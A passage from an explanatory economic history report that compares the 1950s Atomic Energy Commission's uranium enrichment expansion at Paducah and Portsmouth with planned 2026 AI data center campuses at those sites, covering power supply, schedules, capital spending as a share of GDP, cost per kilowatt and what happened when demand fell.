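In return for the lease, the government gets a faster cleanup at SB Energy's expense. The company is also paying for $4.2 billion of new lines and substations, and has agreed to cut its power use or send power to the grid in emergencies. The Energy Department has not promised its own scientists any of the computing, saying only that the data center "could" support research in areas such as fusion and national security. The AEC, by contrast, took all the uranium the old plant produced.

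Very little of this exists yet. Officials held a groundbreaking ceremony in March 2026, when some of the old enrichment buildings had already been demolished. AEP is planning three 765-kilovolt lines around Piketon, including one to Gallia County, where OVEC built Kyger Creek. SB Energy planned to start construction in October, according to Forster (2026) in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*. On November 19, Ohio regulators were still considering the first gas plant (1.7 GW), according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Huge gas power plant and data center planned in southern Ohio* (2026), and the other 7.5 GW was only a plan. OpenAI makes the project conditional on permits, environmental reviews and financing. Gearino (2026), in *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed*, found that analysts saw more potential pitfalls than promise in the project.

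### A smaller campus at Paducah

The Paducah project is at an earlier stage and is simpler, with no Japanese money and no federal stake in the generators. The Energy Department chose Paducah in July 2025 as one of four federal sites for AI data centers. The American Nuclear Society's *Private-sector data center plans advance for Paducah and Savannah River sites* lists the others as Savannah River in South Carolina, Oak Ridge and Idaho National Laboratory. Three of the four sites were part of the 1950s expansion.

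The US Department of Energy asked for offers in November 2025 and announced its choices the following July. Its *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) names Brookfield, an investment firm, to develop and run a 1.8 GW campus on leased federal land. NextEra Energy will build and own 2 GW of gas generation and up to 2.6 GW of batteries. Two electric cooperatives will sell the power to the campus, one at wholesale and one at retail.

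The partners describe the project's power supply as up to 4.6 GW of dedicated generation, according to Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky*. That figure includes batteries, which only store electricity. The generating capacity is 2 GW, about 11 percent above the campus's maximum demand. That margin is half of OVEC's. Batteries can cover a turbine that fails for a few hours, but a longer outage would require power from the grid.

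The partners put the cost at $100 billion, all of it privately funded. That is about $56 billion per gigawatt for the Paducah campus, compared with $12.5 billion for the first phase at Portsmouth. Gas plants and batteries can't account for the difference, so the Paducah figure almost certainly includes the chips and the Portsmouth figure excludes them. Brookfield has not said who will own the chips.

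The department's announcement named no tenant, and it is hard to say who would pay if one came and left. NextEra would still have a grid-connected plant and could sell its power, as OVEC's owners could. Brookfield would have empty buildings. Kentucky's utility regulators must still approve the power agreement, and they could insist on minimum payments like Ohio's. The government lists jobs, tax revenue and surplus power for the region as benefits but gives no figure for the rent. Brookfield says the whole project depends on negotiating and signing the final documents.

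| | Portsmouth, 1950s | Portsmouth, 2026 plan | Paducah, 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | 1.8 GW | about 10 GW | 1.8 GW |
| Land | AEC | Energy Department, and private land under option | Energy Department |
| Plant or buildings | AEC | SB Energy | Brookfield as developer |
| Machinery or chips | AEC | not disclosed | not disclosed |
| Generators | private utilities (OVEC) | disputed: SB Energy or the US government | NextEra |
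| Money for generators | private loans backed by the AEC's contract | Japan, $33.3 billion | private |
| Customer | AEC | OpenAI, with Nvidia's guarantee on part | none named |
| What the government gets | all the enriched uranium | cleanup, grid upgrades, a share of the gas plant's cash | jobs, tax revenue, surplus power |
| State of the project | complete in 1956 | first gas plant awaiting approval | final contracts unsigned |

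### From decision to first power

The new Portsmouth campus should get its first power about as quickly as the original plant started up. Commerce announced the project in February 2026, and the first 800 megawatts are due in 2028, about two to three years later. Truman approved the enrichment expansion in January 1952, and the original Portsmouth plant began enriching uranium in 1954.

In both cases, most of the early power comes from stations that already existed. According to the US Department of Energy, Paducah was enriching uranium in 1952, the year before the Shawnee or Joppa power plants generated any electricity.

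| Project | Approved or announced | First operation | Full load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paducah, 1950s | October 1950 | 1952 | 1956 |
| Portsmouth, 1950s | January 1952 | 1954 | 1956 |
| Portsmouth, new campus | February 2026 | 2028, planned | 2032, planned |
| Paducah, new campus | July 2025 | no date given | 2031 or 2032, planned |

The gap opens after that. The fairest comparison is between the new Paducah campus and the old Portsmouth plant, because each needs 1.8 GW. The AEC's contract called for the full 1,800 megawatts by November 1956, four years and ten months after Truman's decision. The new campus will take between five and a half and seven and a half years from the department's choice of site, depending on when in 2031 or 2032 it is finished. (The Energy Department gives the earlier year and the partners the later one.)

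The two schedules look closer when counted from the choice of companies. OVEC signed in October 1952 and had about four years to reach full load, while Brookfield and NextEra have between four and a half and six and a half years. But the older dates are mostly actual and the newer ones are planned. Both builders at Paducah missed their first targets in the 1950s, and today's developers may miss theirs.

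The new Portsmouth project would build 9.2 GW of gas plants by 2032, or about 1.4 GW a year. The four stations of the 1950s added 4.5 GW in a little under six years, or about 0.8 GW a year. But their capacity equaled 10 percent of the country's average electricity use in 1950, while 9.2 GW is 2 percent of today's.

### Why new power takes longer

Permits are the most obvious possible explanation for the slower pace today, since the main federal environmental laws date from the 1970s. SB Energy needs an Army Corps of Engineers permit because the site has wetlands and streams, and the application involves an environmental review and a study of the local bats. The company also needs state approval for the gas plants. TVA started building Shawnee within three months of the AEC's choice of Paducah, whereas the first new gas plant at Portsmouth was still before regulators nine months after the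 February announcement.

But SB Energy applied for the Army Corps permit at the end of May, more than three months after the announcement, and planned to start building in October, so it seems to have expected the process to take about five months. The project also got federal help in June, when it entered a program that sets a public timetable for every agency's review, according to the Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026). Permits may have delayed the project by half a year or more so far, including the time the company took to apply. They can't explain a schedule that runs to 2032 unless they hold up the later plants for much longer than the first.

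The schedules look roughly as they would if scarce equipment were the main cause of delay, with the phases that don't need new turbines keeping to a 1950s timetable and the others falling behind. The first 800 megawatts at Portsmouth will use mostly existing lines and should arrive in 2028, while the parts that need new gas plants stretch over the following four years. Paducah's schedule allows more than the roughly three years it takes to build a gas plant once the turbines are on hand. The Energy Department said in March that the Portsmouth developers had already secured items with long delivery times, such as high-voltage equipment, but it did not mention turbines.

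The pattern isn't proof, because the new high-voltage lines would produce the same pattern, and OpenAI may not want all 8 GW at once. Equipment was scarce in the 1950s too, but the AEC could help its suppliers get priority over other buyers, so it was usually near the front of the line and less exposed to delays.

Slow grid growth doesn't explain the first phase. In 1950 the government's planners looked for areas that could spare 330 megawatts at once, and Portsmouth can apparently now supply more than twice that. Slow growth matters more for later phases. Manufacturers of turbines and transformers sized their factories for a flat market, so slow growth indirectly caused some of the equipment shortage.

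It also makes utilities more cautious. OVEC's owners could count on growing demand to absorb any power the AEC gave up. A utility that builds for a data center today could be left with unused equipment for much longer, so it wants guarantees before it starts. Ohio regulators took more than a year to settle the data-center rate, and AEP Ohio accepted no new data centers during that time.

The remaining factor is the lack of a federal order. OVEC's customer signed within two weeks of the company's formation. At the new Portsmouth, the customer signed six months after the power plant was announced, and no customer has publicly signed at Paducah. A federal buyer might have saved those months. It would also have made the loans easier to raise, though Nvidia's guarantee now partly serves that purpose.

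Portsmouth is a fair test of how much federal backing can do without an order, because the government has supplied nearly everything else. It provided land, arranged the money for the gas plants, put the project on a faster permitting track and, in its memorandum with Japan, committed to try to find buyers for the output. Ohio's regulators still have not approved the first gas plant, and no public evidence suggests that federal backing has moved SB Energy up the turbine makers' waiting lists. An order would speed things up most if it came with the priority for materials that the AEC's suppliers had, but other customers would then have to wait longer.

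## Capital spending in comparable terms

Between mid-1950 and mid-1956, the AEC spent about $5 billion on new plants of every kind. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle are likely to spend about $800 billion on capital projects in 2026 alone, most of it for AI. Prices have risen about twelvefold since the mid-1950s and GDP about eightyfold, so the raw ratio of 160 to 1 means little. As a share of GDP, AI capital spending is now roughly three to eight times the AEC's in its peak year, depending on which spending counts as AI. The gap in capital spending per unit of electricity is even larger.

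### What the AEC's totals cover

Published figures for the AEC's capital spending range from $1.9 billion to almost $9 billion, mainly because they cover different things. Jordan's $1.9 billion covers the new diffusion plants at Paducah and Portsmouth and three diffusion buildings added at Oak Ridge. It includes one Oak Ridge building that the AEC started in 1949, before Truman's first decision, and excludes the wartime plant.

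The Atomic Energy Commission (1957) valued all its diffusion plants at $2.3 billion in June 1956, which was 34.5 percent of its total investment in plant. The extra $0.4 billion is presumably the wartime plant. Plutonium reactors and the works that processed their fuel made up another 23 percent of the total. The rest included weapons factories, laboratories and the towns the AEC owned.

Some early estimates were much too high. TIME described Portsmouth as a $1.2 billion plant when the AEC chose the site in 1952. Jordan valued the Oak Ridge cascade buildings at about $840 million, which leaves roughly $1.5 billion for Paducah and Portsmouth together. Paducah had the larger load, so Portsmouth is very unlikely to have cost $1.2 billion.

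The estimates for the two expansion programs are also poor guides to what the AEC spent. The $1.4 billion estimate for the October 1950 program was too low. By early 1952 the plutonium complex in South Carolina alone was expected to cost $1.25 billion, according to TIME. Congress appropriated $3.6 billion for the AEC in fiscal 1951 and 1952, and operations cost about $1.2 billion, leaving roughly $2.5 billion for construction. Some of that may have gone to projects outside the program, but the program's final cost was probably nearer $2.5 billion than $1.4 billion.

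Estimates for the January 1952 program were instead too high. They ranged from $4.2 billion to $5.4 billion, and historians often repeat a figure of $4.9 billion. Congress voted $3.3 billion for plant and equipment in fiscal 1953 and added small amounts in the next three years. In 1956 the AEC moved $571 million of its construction money to operations, apparently because it no longer needed the money for building. Over the four years, Congress provided a net $3.3 billion for plants of all kinds, well under the lowest estimate for the program.

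The AEC's record of construction costs avoids these problems because it measures work done rather than plans or appropriations. It covers all AEC plants. Federal fiscal years then ran from July to June, so fiscal 1954 ended in June 1954.

| Fiscal year | Construction costs | In 2026 dollars | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | $0.46 billion | $6 billion | 0.14% |
| 1952 | $1.08 billion | $13 billion | 0.30% |
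| 1953 | $1.13 billion | $14 billion | 0.29% |
| 1954 | $1.22 billion | $15 billion | 0.31% |
| 1955 | $0.84 billion | $10 billion | 0.21% |
| 1956 | $0.30 billion | $4 billion | 0.07% |
| Total | $5.03 billion | $60 billion | 1.3% of one year's GDP |

The 2026 dollar figures are the original figures multiplied by twelve to account for the rise in consumer prices. Building costs have risen faster than consumer prices, so building the same plants today would cost more than $60 billion. The last column is based on GDP, which was about $388 billion in the year to June 1954. $1.215 billion is 0.31 percent of that, and the same share of 2026 GDP, about $32 trillion, would be $100 billion.

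### Almost $7 billion or almost $9 billion

Two sources give conflicting totals for the AEC's capital investment. At the start of 1957, TIME reported that it had grown from $1.2 billion in 1947 to almost $7 billion. Rhodes, in the passage reproduced in *Making of the Atomic Bomb; Dark Sun*, wrote that it had grown from $1.4 billion in 1947 to almost $9 billion by 1955.

The AEC's accounts support the lower figure. They list plant and equipment, including unfinished construction, at $5.7 billion in June 1954, $6.5 billion in June 1955 and about $6.8 billion in December 1956. These are original costs, before depreciation, so the AEC can't have had $9 billion of plant in 1955.

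The $9 billion probably came from the equity line of the same balance sheet. In June 1955 the AEC's equity, what it owned minus what it owed, was $8.84 billion. Its plants, after depreciation, made up $5.4 billion of that. Most of the rest was $2.2 billion of cash, nearly all of it appropriated by Congress but not yet spent, and $1.3 billion of uranium and other stocks. Rhodes or his source may have read the equity figure as capital investment. No surviving note confirms this, but no other large total in the 1955 accounts fits "almost $9 billion" as well.

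Government spending on the whole nuclear program was higher still, at $13.8 billion from 1940 to June 1956. That total includes the Manhattan Project, plant operating costs and uranium purchases. Plants and equipment accounted for a little under half.

### Bigger than General Motors

In early 1952, TIME put the AEC's plant and equipment at $2.174 billion and reported that the agency was already bigger than General Motors. The expansion then under way would make it bigger than General Motors and U.S. Steel combined. TIME also expected the AEC to get another $6 billion, which would take it past the Bell Telephone System, the country's largest business.

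Another $6 billion would have brought the AEC's plant to more than $8 billion, but it probably never reached that level, since it had about $6.8 billion at the end of 1956. Rhodes's version of the comparison is more doubtful. He wrote that the AEC's investment exceeded that of General Motors, Bethlehem Steel, U.S. Steel, Alcoa, DuPont and Goodyear combined, but he used the $9 billion figure. With $6.5 billion of plant, the AEC may or may not have exceeded the six companies' total.

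The companies with the most capital are now building the data centers themselves. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta have spent more than $2 trillion on capital projects since they were founded, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of company reports.

### Company spending from 2025 to 2027

Capital spending by the large cloud companies rose from 0.3 percent of American GDP in 2019 to 1.4 percent in 2025, according to *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026), by the chief economist at the investment firm Apollo Global Management. With GDP at about $31 trillion, 1.4 percent is roughly $430 billion.

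The five hyperscalers spent $330 billion in the first half of 2026, and analysts expected them to spend $469 billion in the second half, according to a Barron's analysis in Mint (2026). The full-year total would be $799 billion, or 2.5 percent of GDP. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports a total of $230.4 billion from the companies' filings for the latest quarter, which is in line with the forecast and up from $105.8 billion a year earlier.

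Four of the five have given forecasts for the calendar year. The spending column comes from *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar!* (2026) on the Turkish financial site Hisse.net, and the forecasts come from Fitzgerald.

| Company | Spent January to September 2026 | 2026 forecast in January | 2026 forecast in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $176 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $132 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
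| Microsoft | $106 billion | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $83 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $497 billion | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Fitzgerald's total for the nine months is higher, at more than $515 billion. The $497 billion covers only purchases of property and equipment, while he also includes finance leases, which are long-term rentals that work much like buying on credit. These leases probably account for most of the difference.

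Sources disagree about which year Microsoft's $170 billion covers. Fitzgerald treats it as calendar 2026, while UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期* (2026), from a Taiwanese newspaper, at one point assigns it to the fiscal year ending in June 2027. The calendar year fits better. Microsoft spent $45 billion in the July–September quarter and expected to spend more than $50 billion in the next. If the $170 billion covered the fiscal year, only about $75 billion would be left for January–June 2027, when the company expects its spending to accelerate.

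Oracle forecasts $92.5 billion in capital spending for its fiscal year ending in May 2027, according to the German investor site aktiencheck.de's *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026). Adding that to the other four forecasts gives a little more than $800 billion, close to Barron's figure, although the periods don't quite match.

Forecasts for 2027 are much less certain. Slok's consensus figure for the hyperscalers is about 3 percent of GDP, or roughly $1 trillion, a year from 2027 to 2029. Bank of America forecasts up to $1.163 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), which would leave the companies spending about $163 billion more than they take in. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, has cited forecasts of $1.3 trillion (Lightsource, 2026), but Nvidia sells the chips and benefits if customers believe in a long boom.

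Analysts have so far underestimated capital spending. Barron's found that they had raised their 2027 estimates for the five companies by an average of 183 percent, compared with an average revision of 33 percent over the past decade. The estimate for Alphabet rose from $82 billion to $301 billion.

The five companies could still run short of money. In the latest quarter they spent $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, and only Microsoft covered its spending from its own cash. In a November survey of fund managers that PYMNTS cites, 52 percent expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months. The $799 billion for 2026 is nearly settled, but the trillion dollars for 2027 depends on lenders and shareholders as well as demand for AI.

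### American, worldwide and AI-only totals

The $799 billion for 2026 covers all capital spending by five American companies, on any kind of project anywhere in the world. *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs 2026) reports a similar figure of $800 billion from the research firm TS Lombard, but that figure covers worldwide investment in AI and data centers, with the United States accounting for more than 80 percent.

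TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, expects nine cloud providers to spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The nine are the five American hyperscalers and four Chinese companies (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu), whose spending is not part of the cost of the American buildout.

The hyperscalers' totals also leave out some American AI spending. CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent computing to AI companies, plan to spend $38 billion and $27 billion in 2026. Microsoft is one of their customers, and its capital spending does not include plain rentals. Meta owns only 20 percent of new data-center projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are expected to cost $41 billion, and will rent the buildings when they are finished.

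The totals also include spending on things other than AI. In the third quarter, Amazon spent $51 billion of its $79 billion, or 65 percent, on its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, and much of the rest on warehouses and delivery. Not all cloud computing is AI, and none of the five companies reports AI spending separately.

The website AI Frontier has estimated AI's share of capital spending at 60 percent for Amazon, 85 percent for Alphabet, 90 percent for Microsoft and 95 percent for Meta and Oracle. Together, these shares came to $558 billion, or 81 percent of an earlier total of $687 billion. The percentages are rough because the site drew them from analysts' commentary and combined them by its own method. If 81 percent of the $799 billion total were also for AI, that would be about $650 billion, or 2 percent of GDP.

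TS Lombard also estimates U.S. investment in AI and data centers at 2 percent of GDP. The two estimates agree partly by chance, since one leaves out smaller builders and the other leaves out foreign sites.

National statistics give a much lower estimate. In *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, Juniewicz (2026) of Epoch AI put AI investment inside the United States at about 0.8 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. The estimate counts only computer spending above the earlier trend, plus data-center construction and networking equipment. All computing infrastructure came to 1.5 percent of GDP, compared with an average of 0.7 percent from 2015 to 2022.

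The gap between 0.8 and 2 percent has several causes. Spending grew quickly during 2026, so first-quarter spending was well below the year's average. Juniewicz's method also treats the earlier level of computer purchases as unrelated to AI, although companies may have shifted some of that money to AI. Imports also contribute to the gap. Advisor Perspectives (2025) attributed a similar gap in 2025 mainly to imported equipment, since net imports of information technology had risen by almost half a percent of GDP in two years.

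A cautious figure for the AI buildout in early 2026 is 0.8 percent, about 2.6 times the AEC's 0.31 percent. A reasonable figure for all of 2026 is 2 percent, about 6.5 times the AEC's. Counting all five hyperscalers' capital spending raises the ratio to 8.

### Manhattan, Apollo and mixed totals

According to Epoch AI, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of GDP at its peak, and NASA cost about 0.8 percent at the height of the Apollo program. Epoch AI converted these shares to $122 billion and $244 billion a year, but with GDP at $32 trillion, they would now be closer to $130 billion and $255 billion.

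The AEC's accounts confirm the Manhattan Project figure. The War Department paid out $859 million for the project in fiscal 1945, or 0.38 percent of that year's GDP of about $225 billion.

Epoch AI's percentages cover everything the two programs spent, including wages, research and running costs, so they can't be compared with the AEC's construction costs alone. The AEC's total payments peaked at $1.93 billion in fiscal 1954, or 0.5 percent of GDP. The nuclear program therefore took a larger share of the economy in the mid-1950s than it had during the war, though a smaller share than NASA took in the 1960s.

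| | Share of GDP in one year | Same share of 2026 GDP | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEC construction, fiscal 1954 | 0.3% | $100 billion | plants only |
| Manhattan Project, peak | 0.4% | $130 billion | all spending |
| AEC payments, fiscal 1954 | 0.5% | $160 billion | all spending |
| NASA, Apollo peak | 0.8% | $255 billion | all spending |
| AI investment in the U.S., early 2026 | 0.8% | $255 billion | capital only |
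| AI and data centers in the U.S., 2026 | 2% | $640 billion | capital only |
| Five hyperscalers, 2026 | 2.5% | $799 billion | all their capital spending, worldwide |

The AI rows leave out salaries and electricity, both large expenses, so the table understates how much bigger the AI effort is than the government programs.

Some earlier investment booms took a larger share of GDP. Slok puts telecommunications investment at 1.2 percent of GDP in 2000 and housing at 6.6 percent in 2005. An estimate in Advisor Perspectives puts railroad investment at 6 percent at its peak. TS Lombard expects the AI buildout to overtake the railroad boom as the country's biggest infrastructure project, but AI investment would have to triple as a share of GDP to match the railroads.

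Press comparisons often set one program's total cost against another's annual spending. Lightsource, for example, notes that the hyperscalers now spend as much every five months as Apollo did in thirteen years ($25.8 billion at the time, or about $309 billion after inflation). The arithmetic is right, but it adjusts only for inflation. As a share of GDP, the hyperscalers take about four months to spend what NASA spent in its peak year.

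The choice of measure changes the result even more for the Manhattan Project. TechRadar (2026) compares almost $1.6 trillion invested in AI since 2013 with the project's inflation-adjusted cost of $36 billion, a ratio of 44 to 1. As a share of GDP, the hyperscalers' 2026 spending is about 6 times the Manhattan Project's in its peak year.

Comparing a cumulative total with a yearly figure can also make the AI buildout look too small. The AEC's $6.8 billion of plant in 1956, accumulated over fourteen years, was about 1.5 percent of that year's GDP. The comparable figure for AI is the $2 trillion that four hyperscalers have spent over their lifetimes, which is more than 6 percent of GDP, or about four times the AEC's share. That total includes warehouses and a good deal of equipment that has since worn out. Using only the hyperscalers' 2026 spending, 2.5 percent of GDP, would make the AI buildout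 look less than twice as large as the AEC's.

### Dollars per kilowatt

Capital cost per kilowatt shows how much machinery each program needed for a given electrical load. The three diffusion plants drew about 6 GW at full capacity in the early 1970s. Dividing the $2.3 billion they had cost by 6 million kilowatts gives about $390 per kilowatt, or $4,600 in 2026 dollars. Jordan's figure of $1.9 billion, which covers only the new plants, gives $320, or $3,800 in 2026 dollars. The load in 1956 may have been somewhat lower, which would raise both figures a little.

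Epoch AI estimated the cost of construction and computing equipment for OpenAI's Abilene campus at $32 billion. It treats the site as drawing about 1 GW, which works out to about $32,000 per kilowatt. Crusoe, the developer, plans to reach 1.2 GW. If the $32 billion covers all of that capacity, the cost is about $27,000 per kilowatt.

Epoch AI estimates a higher cost for a typical site, at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of that, and buildings, land, cooling, electrical systems and labor for the other $14 billion. Cooling and power conversion add about 14 percent to the load, so the cost is about $39,000 per kilowatt of total site power.

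Foxconn, which assembles servers, estimates that a 1 GW data center using Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips would cost up to $47 billion, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Its around 3,557 racks would cost about $9.1 million each, or $32 billion in total.

Figures from the research firm Bernstein imply a lower total of roughly $30 billion to $35 billion per gigawatt. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports Bernstein's finding that 3 to 4 percent of the cost comes to $1 billion to $1.2 billion per gigawatt.

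| | Capital cost | Load | Cost per kilowatt, 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| New diffusion plants | $1.9 billion (1950s dollars) | 6 GW | $3,800 |
| All diffusion plants, 1956 | $2.3 billion (dollars of the day) | 6 GW | $4,600 |
| Abilene | $32 billion | 1–1.2 GW | $27,000–32,000 |
| Bernstein's estimate | $30–35 billion | 1 GW | $30,000–35,000 |
| Epoch AI's typical site | $44 billion | 1.14 GW, of which 1 GW is servers | $39,000 |
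| Foxconn's Vera Rubin estimate | up to $47 billion | 1 GW | up to $47,000 |

An AI data center therefore costs six to twelve times as much per kilowatt as a diffusion plant, and typically close to ten times. The sources don't always specify whether a gigawatt refers to the power of the servers or of the whole site, but the choice changes the cost per kilowatt by only about a seventh.

The first phase planned for the old Portsmouth enrichment site would cost $12,500 per kilowatt without computers, close to Epoch AI's estimate of $14,000 per kilowatt for everything except hardware. The plan for the old Paducah site comes to $56,000 per kilowatt, more than any estimate in the table, partly because it includes gas plants and batteries.

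### Why AI needs so much capital per kilowatt

A diffusion plant's barriers were hard to make, but the rest of its machinery was heavy industrial equipment that used a lot of power for its price. By contrast, a Vera Rubin rack costs $9.1 million and accounts for about 280 kilowatts of the site's load, so the computers cost over $32,000 per kilowatt, excluding the building.

About two-thirds of the money in AI data centers goes to computing equipment. Epoch AI puts the share at 68 percent for a typical site. Alphabet reported that servers and networking made up about 65 percent of its technical spending in the third quarter, and Microsoft put about 75 percent of its capital spending into short-lived assets such as chips, up from about 50 percent a year earlier. Creative Strategies' *The AI Infrastructure Buildout* divides about $716 billion of capital spending into $430 billion for computing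 hardware, $72 billion for networking and $214 billion for physical infrastructure, so hardware and networking together make up 70 percent.

The AEC spent a much larger share of its money on construction than AI companies do. In June 1952 its contractors employed 84,608 construction workers, more than half of the nuclear program's workforce. An AI company's largest purchase is finished machines from other companies, which have spent heavily on factories to make them.

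The price of those machines also includes other companies' profits. Bernstein found that the foundries that make chips, the memory makers and the suppliers of chip-making equipment each capture only 3 to 4 percent of a data center's capital cost. Much of the price of the chips therefore seems to go to their designers, chiefly Nvidia. The AEC paid its contractors far less profit. Du Pont built the South Carolina complex for a fee of $1, and many other firms worked for their costs plus a fixed fee. TIME reported that AEC officials were unsure whether the companies were being patriotic or wanted early access to a new technology.

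Electricity bills take far longer to equal the construction cost of an AI data center than they did for a diffusion plant. At the AEC's 1970 price of 0.45 cents per kilowatt-hour, a kilowatt drawn all year cost $39, so a diffusion plant's electricity bills equaled its construction cost in about ten years. Epoch AI's typical data center would use $590 million of electricity a year, which would take 75 years to equal its construction cost. Foxconn expects a bill of $1.3 billion a year, which would still take 36 years.

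Power stations cost much more relative to the Portsmouth enrichment plant than they would relative to the new data center. The two that private utilities built for the enrichment plant cost $440 million, or about $240 for each kilowatt it needed, which was more than 60 percent of the per-kilowatt cost of diffusion plants. The gas plants planned for the new Portsmouth campus would cost about $33 billion for a 10 GW load, or $3,300 per kilowatt, which is less than a tenth of the data center's cost.

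AI needs so much capital per kilowatt that its share of national electricity understates its capital spending relative to the economy. In 1956 the AEC used 9.6 percent of American electricity, and its construction spending had never exceeded 0.31 percent of GDP in a year. AI used 1 to 2 percent of electricity in 2025, but its capital spending is already 0.8 to 2 percent of GDP.

If AI data centers used 9.6 percent of today's electricity, matching the AEC's share, they would need about 400 TWh a year. Epoch AI's typical site uses 7.1 TWh a year per gigawatt of servers, so this would take about 57 GW of servers. At $44 billion per gigawatt, they would cost $2.5 trillion, or nearly 8 percent of a year's GDP. Between 1951 and 1956, the AEC spent the equivalent of 1.3 percent of a year's GDP on the plants that brought it to that share, including reactors and weapons factories, in addition to those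 it had inherited from the war.

The same 1.3 percent of GDP today would be about $425 billion. At $44 billion per gigawatt, that would buy just under 10 GW of AI servers and the buildings to house them. They would use about 69 TWh a year, or 1.6 percent of U.S. electricity.

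## How long the assets last and who pays when demand falls

The AEC's diffusion plants ran for about half a century, but the military needed their full output for only about eight years after the expansion was complete. After that, someone had to use or pay for the electricity from the four power stations that utilities had built to supply the plants. This was easy in the 1960s, when demand for power was growing quickly, but expensive in the 1980s. An owner of AI data centers also risks having to pay for buildings and power after demand falls, and has to keep buying chips as well.

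### Too much capacity by 1953

History Associates found that by mid-1952, a few months after Truman approved the second expansion, planned output already exceeded the Defense Department's requirements. By 1953 the AEC's commissioners had concluded that they had overbuilt. President Eisenhower wanted savings, and Lewis Strauss, the new chairman, ordered a review, which had modest results. The AEC put a nearly finished plutonium fabrication plant in South Carolina on standby, saving about $1 million a year, and never built the sixth reactor planned there. It had already cancelled an explosives plant in Illinois.

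These cuts did not include enrichment. The power contracts may be one reason, because the AEC had just accepted full liability if it cancelled its agreement with OVEC. The diffusion plants' load peaked three years after the AEC judged its system too large.

### The cuts of 1964

In 1962 President Kennedy ordered the AEC to match production to the Defense Department's stockpile projections for the next ten years. The staff first thought that lowering output at all three diffusion plants would be enough. In February 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the AEC that weapons would need 20 to 50 percent less plutonium by the end of that period, so reactors had to close as well.

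President Johnson announced the first cuts in January 1964 and a deeper cut for uranium in April. Together they would bring enriched uranium production 40 percent below the planned level. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the April speech, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced reductions of his own at the same time.

The Atomic Energy Commission (1965) expected the diffusion plants' load to fall from 5,250 megawatts to 2,970 by 1968, a drop of 43 percent. Portsmouth would use 1,100 megawatts less, Oak Ridge 805 less and Paducah 375 less. Oak Ridge shut its two oldest process buildings in June 1964, after less than twenty years of use. The cuts would eliminate only about 505 of the plants' 5,100 jobs. A half-idle diffusion plant still needs most of its staff, and its owner has already paid for the machinery, so nearly all the savings were in electricity.

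The AEC also kept buying uranium ore concentrate under long contracts with American mills. If the mills postponed about 15,000 tons of deliveries, it offered to buy the same amount again in 1969 and 1970, at $5.50 to $6 a pound instead of $8. It wanted to keep the mines in business until nuclear power stations needed their uranium.

OVEC's 1952 contract gives a rough idea of what it cost the AEC to give up the electricity. Portsmouth reached full load in late 1956, so 1964 was about its eighth year of full operation, when cancelling cost 12 months of demand charges. The plant cut its load by 600 megawatts that year, a third of the original 1,800. If the schedule applied to partial reductions, the AEC would have owed about $9 million, a third of OVEC's annual debt payment, plus a share of wages and other fixed costs. The remaining 500 megawatts of cuts came more slowly, and from late 1966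 the charge was zero. The gradual timetable may have saved money as well as softened the job losses.

The utilities had little trouble finding other buyers. The three plants gave up 2,280 megawatts, enough to supply about 20 TWh a year. National electricity use grew by that much every three months, on average, during the 1960s.

### Civilian fuel

In August 1964 Congress ended the rule that only the government could own enriched uranium. From 1969 the AEC could use its plants to enrich uranium that power companies owned, for a fee. The AEC expected American nuclear capacity to grow from less than 1 GW in 1964 to between 60 and 90 GW by 1980. (It reached a little over 50.)

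Orders soon exceeded the plants' capacity. By the mid-1970s, according to papers in the Ford Library, the government had promised fuel for several hundred nuclear power stations, had been unable to accept new orders since mid-1974, and was spending $1 billion to raise capacity by 60 percent.

Electricity was also short. According to GAO's *Department of Energy's Uranium Enrichment Activities* (1978), the plants had run below capacity since 1972 because TVA could not deliver enough power. The Energy Department, which had inherited the plants from the AEC, expected this to continue until 1984. In 1978 it nevertheless negotiated a small cut in its purchases from TVA in case demand for enrichment turned out lower in the 1980s.

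Demand for American enrichment turned out much lower than expected because utilities delayed or cancelled nuclear power stations and European enrichment plants took customers. *Uranium Enrichment*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office (Mahrenholz and Quasebarth, 1983), found that the Energy Department had contracts to supply 32 million SWU a year by 1990 but might be asked for only 20 million. The United States had once held a monopoly, but its share of the world market had fallen to 60 percent. Foreign suppliers charged $100 to $120 per SWU, while the department charged $140 because the law required it to recover its full costs.

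The department's costs included electricity it did not use, so it had to raise its price when sales fell. The increase gave customers another reason to leave.

### Power that nobody used

GAO's *Data on DOE's Uranium Enrichment Power Contracts and the Cost of Power* (1983), written for a senator who was worried about TVA's customers, reports that DOE had contracted for 3,165 megawatts from TVA to run Oak Ridge and Paducah in fiscal 1983 but expected to take 1,752. DOE's other two suppliers had let it reduce its commitments.

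| | TVA | OVEC | Electric Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants supplied | Oak Ridge, Paducah | Portsmouth | Paducah |
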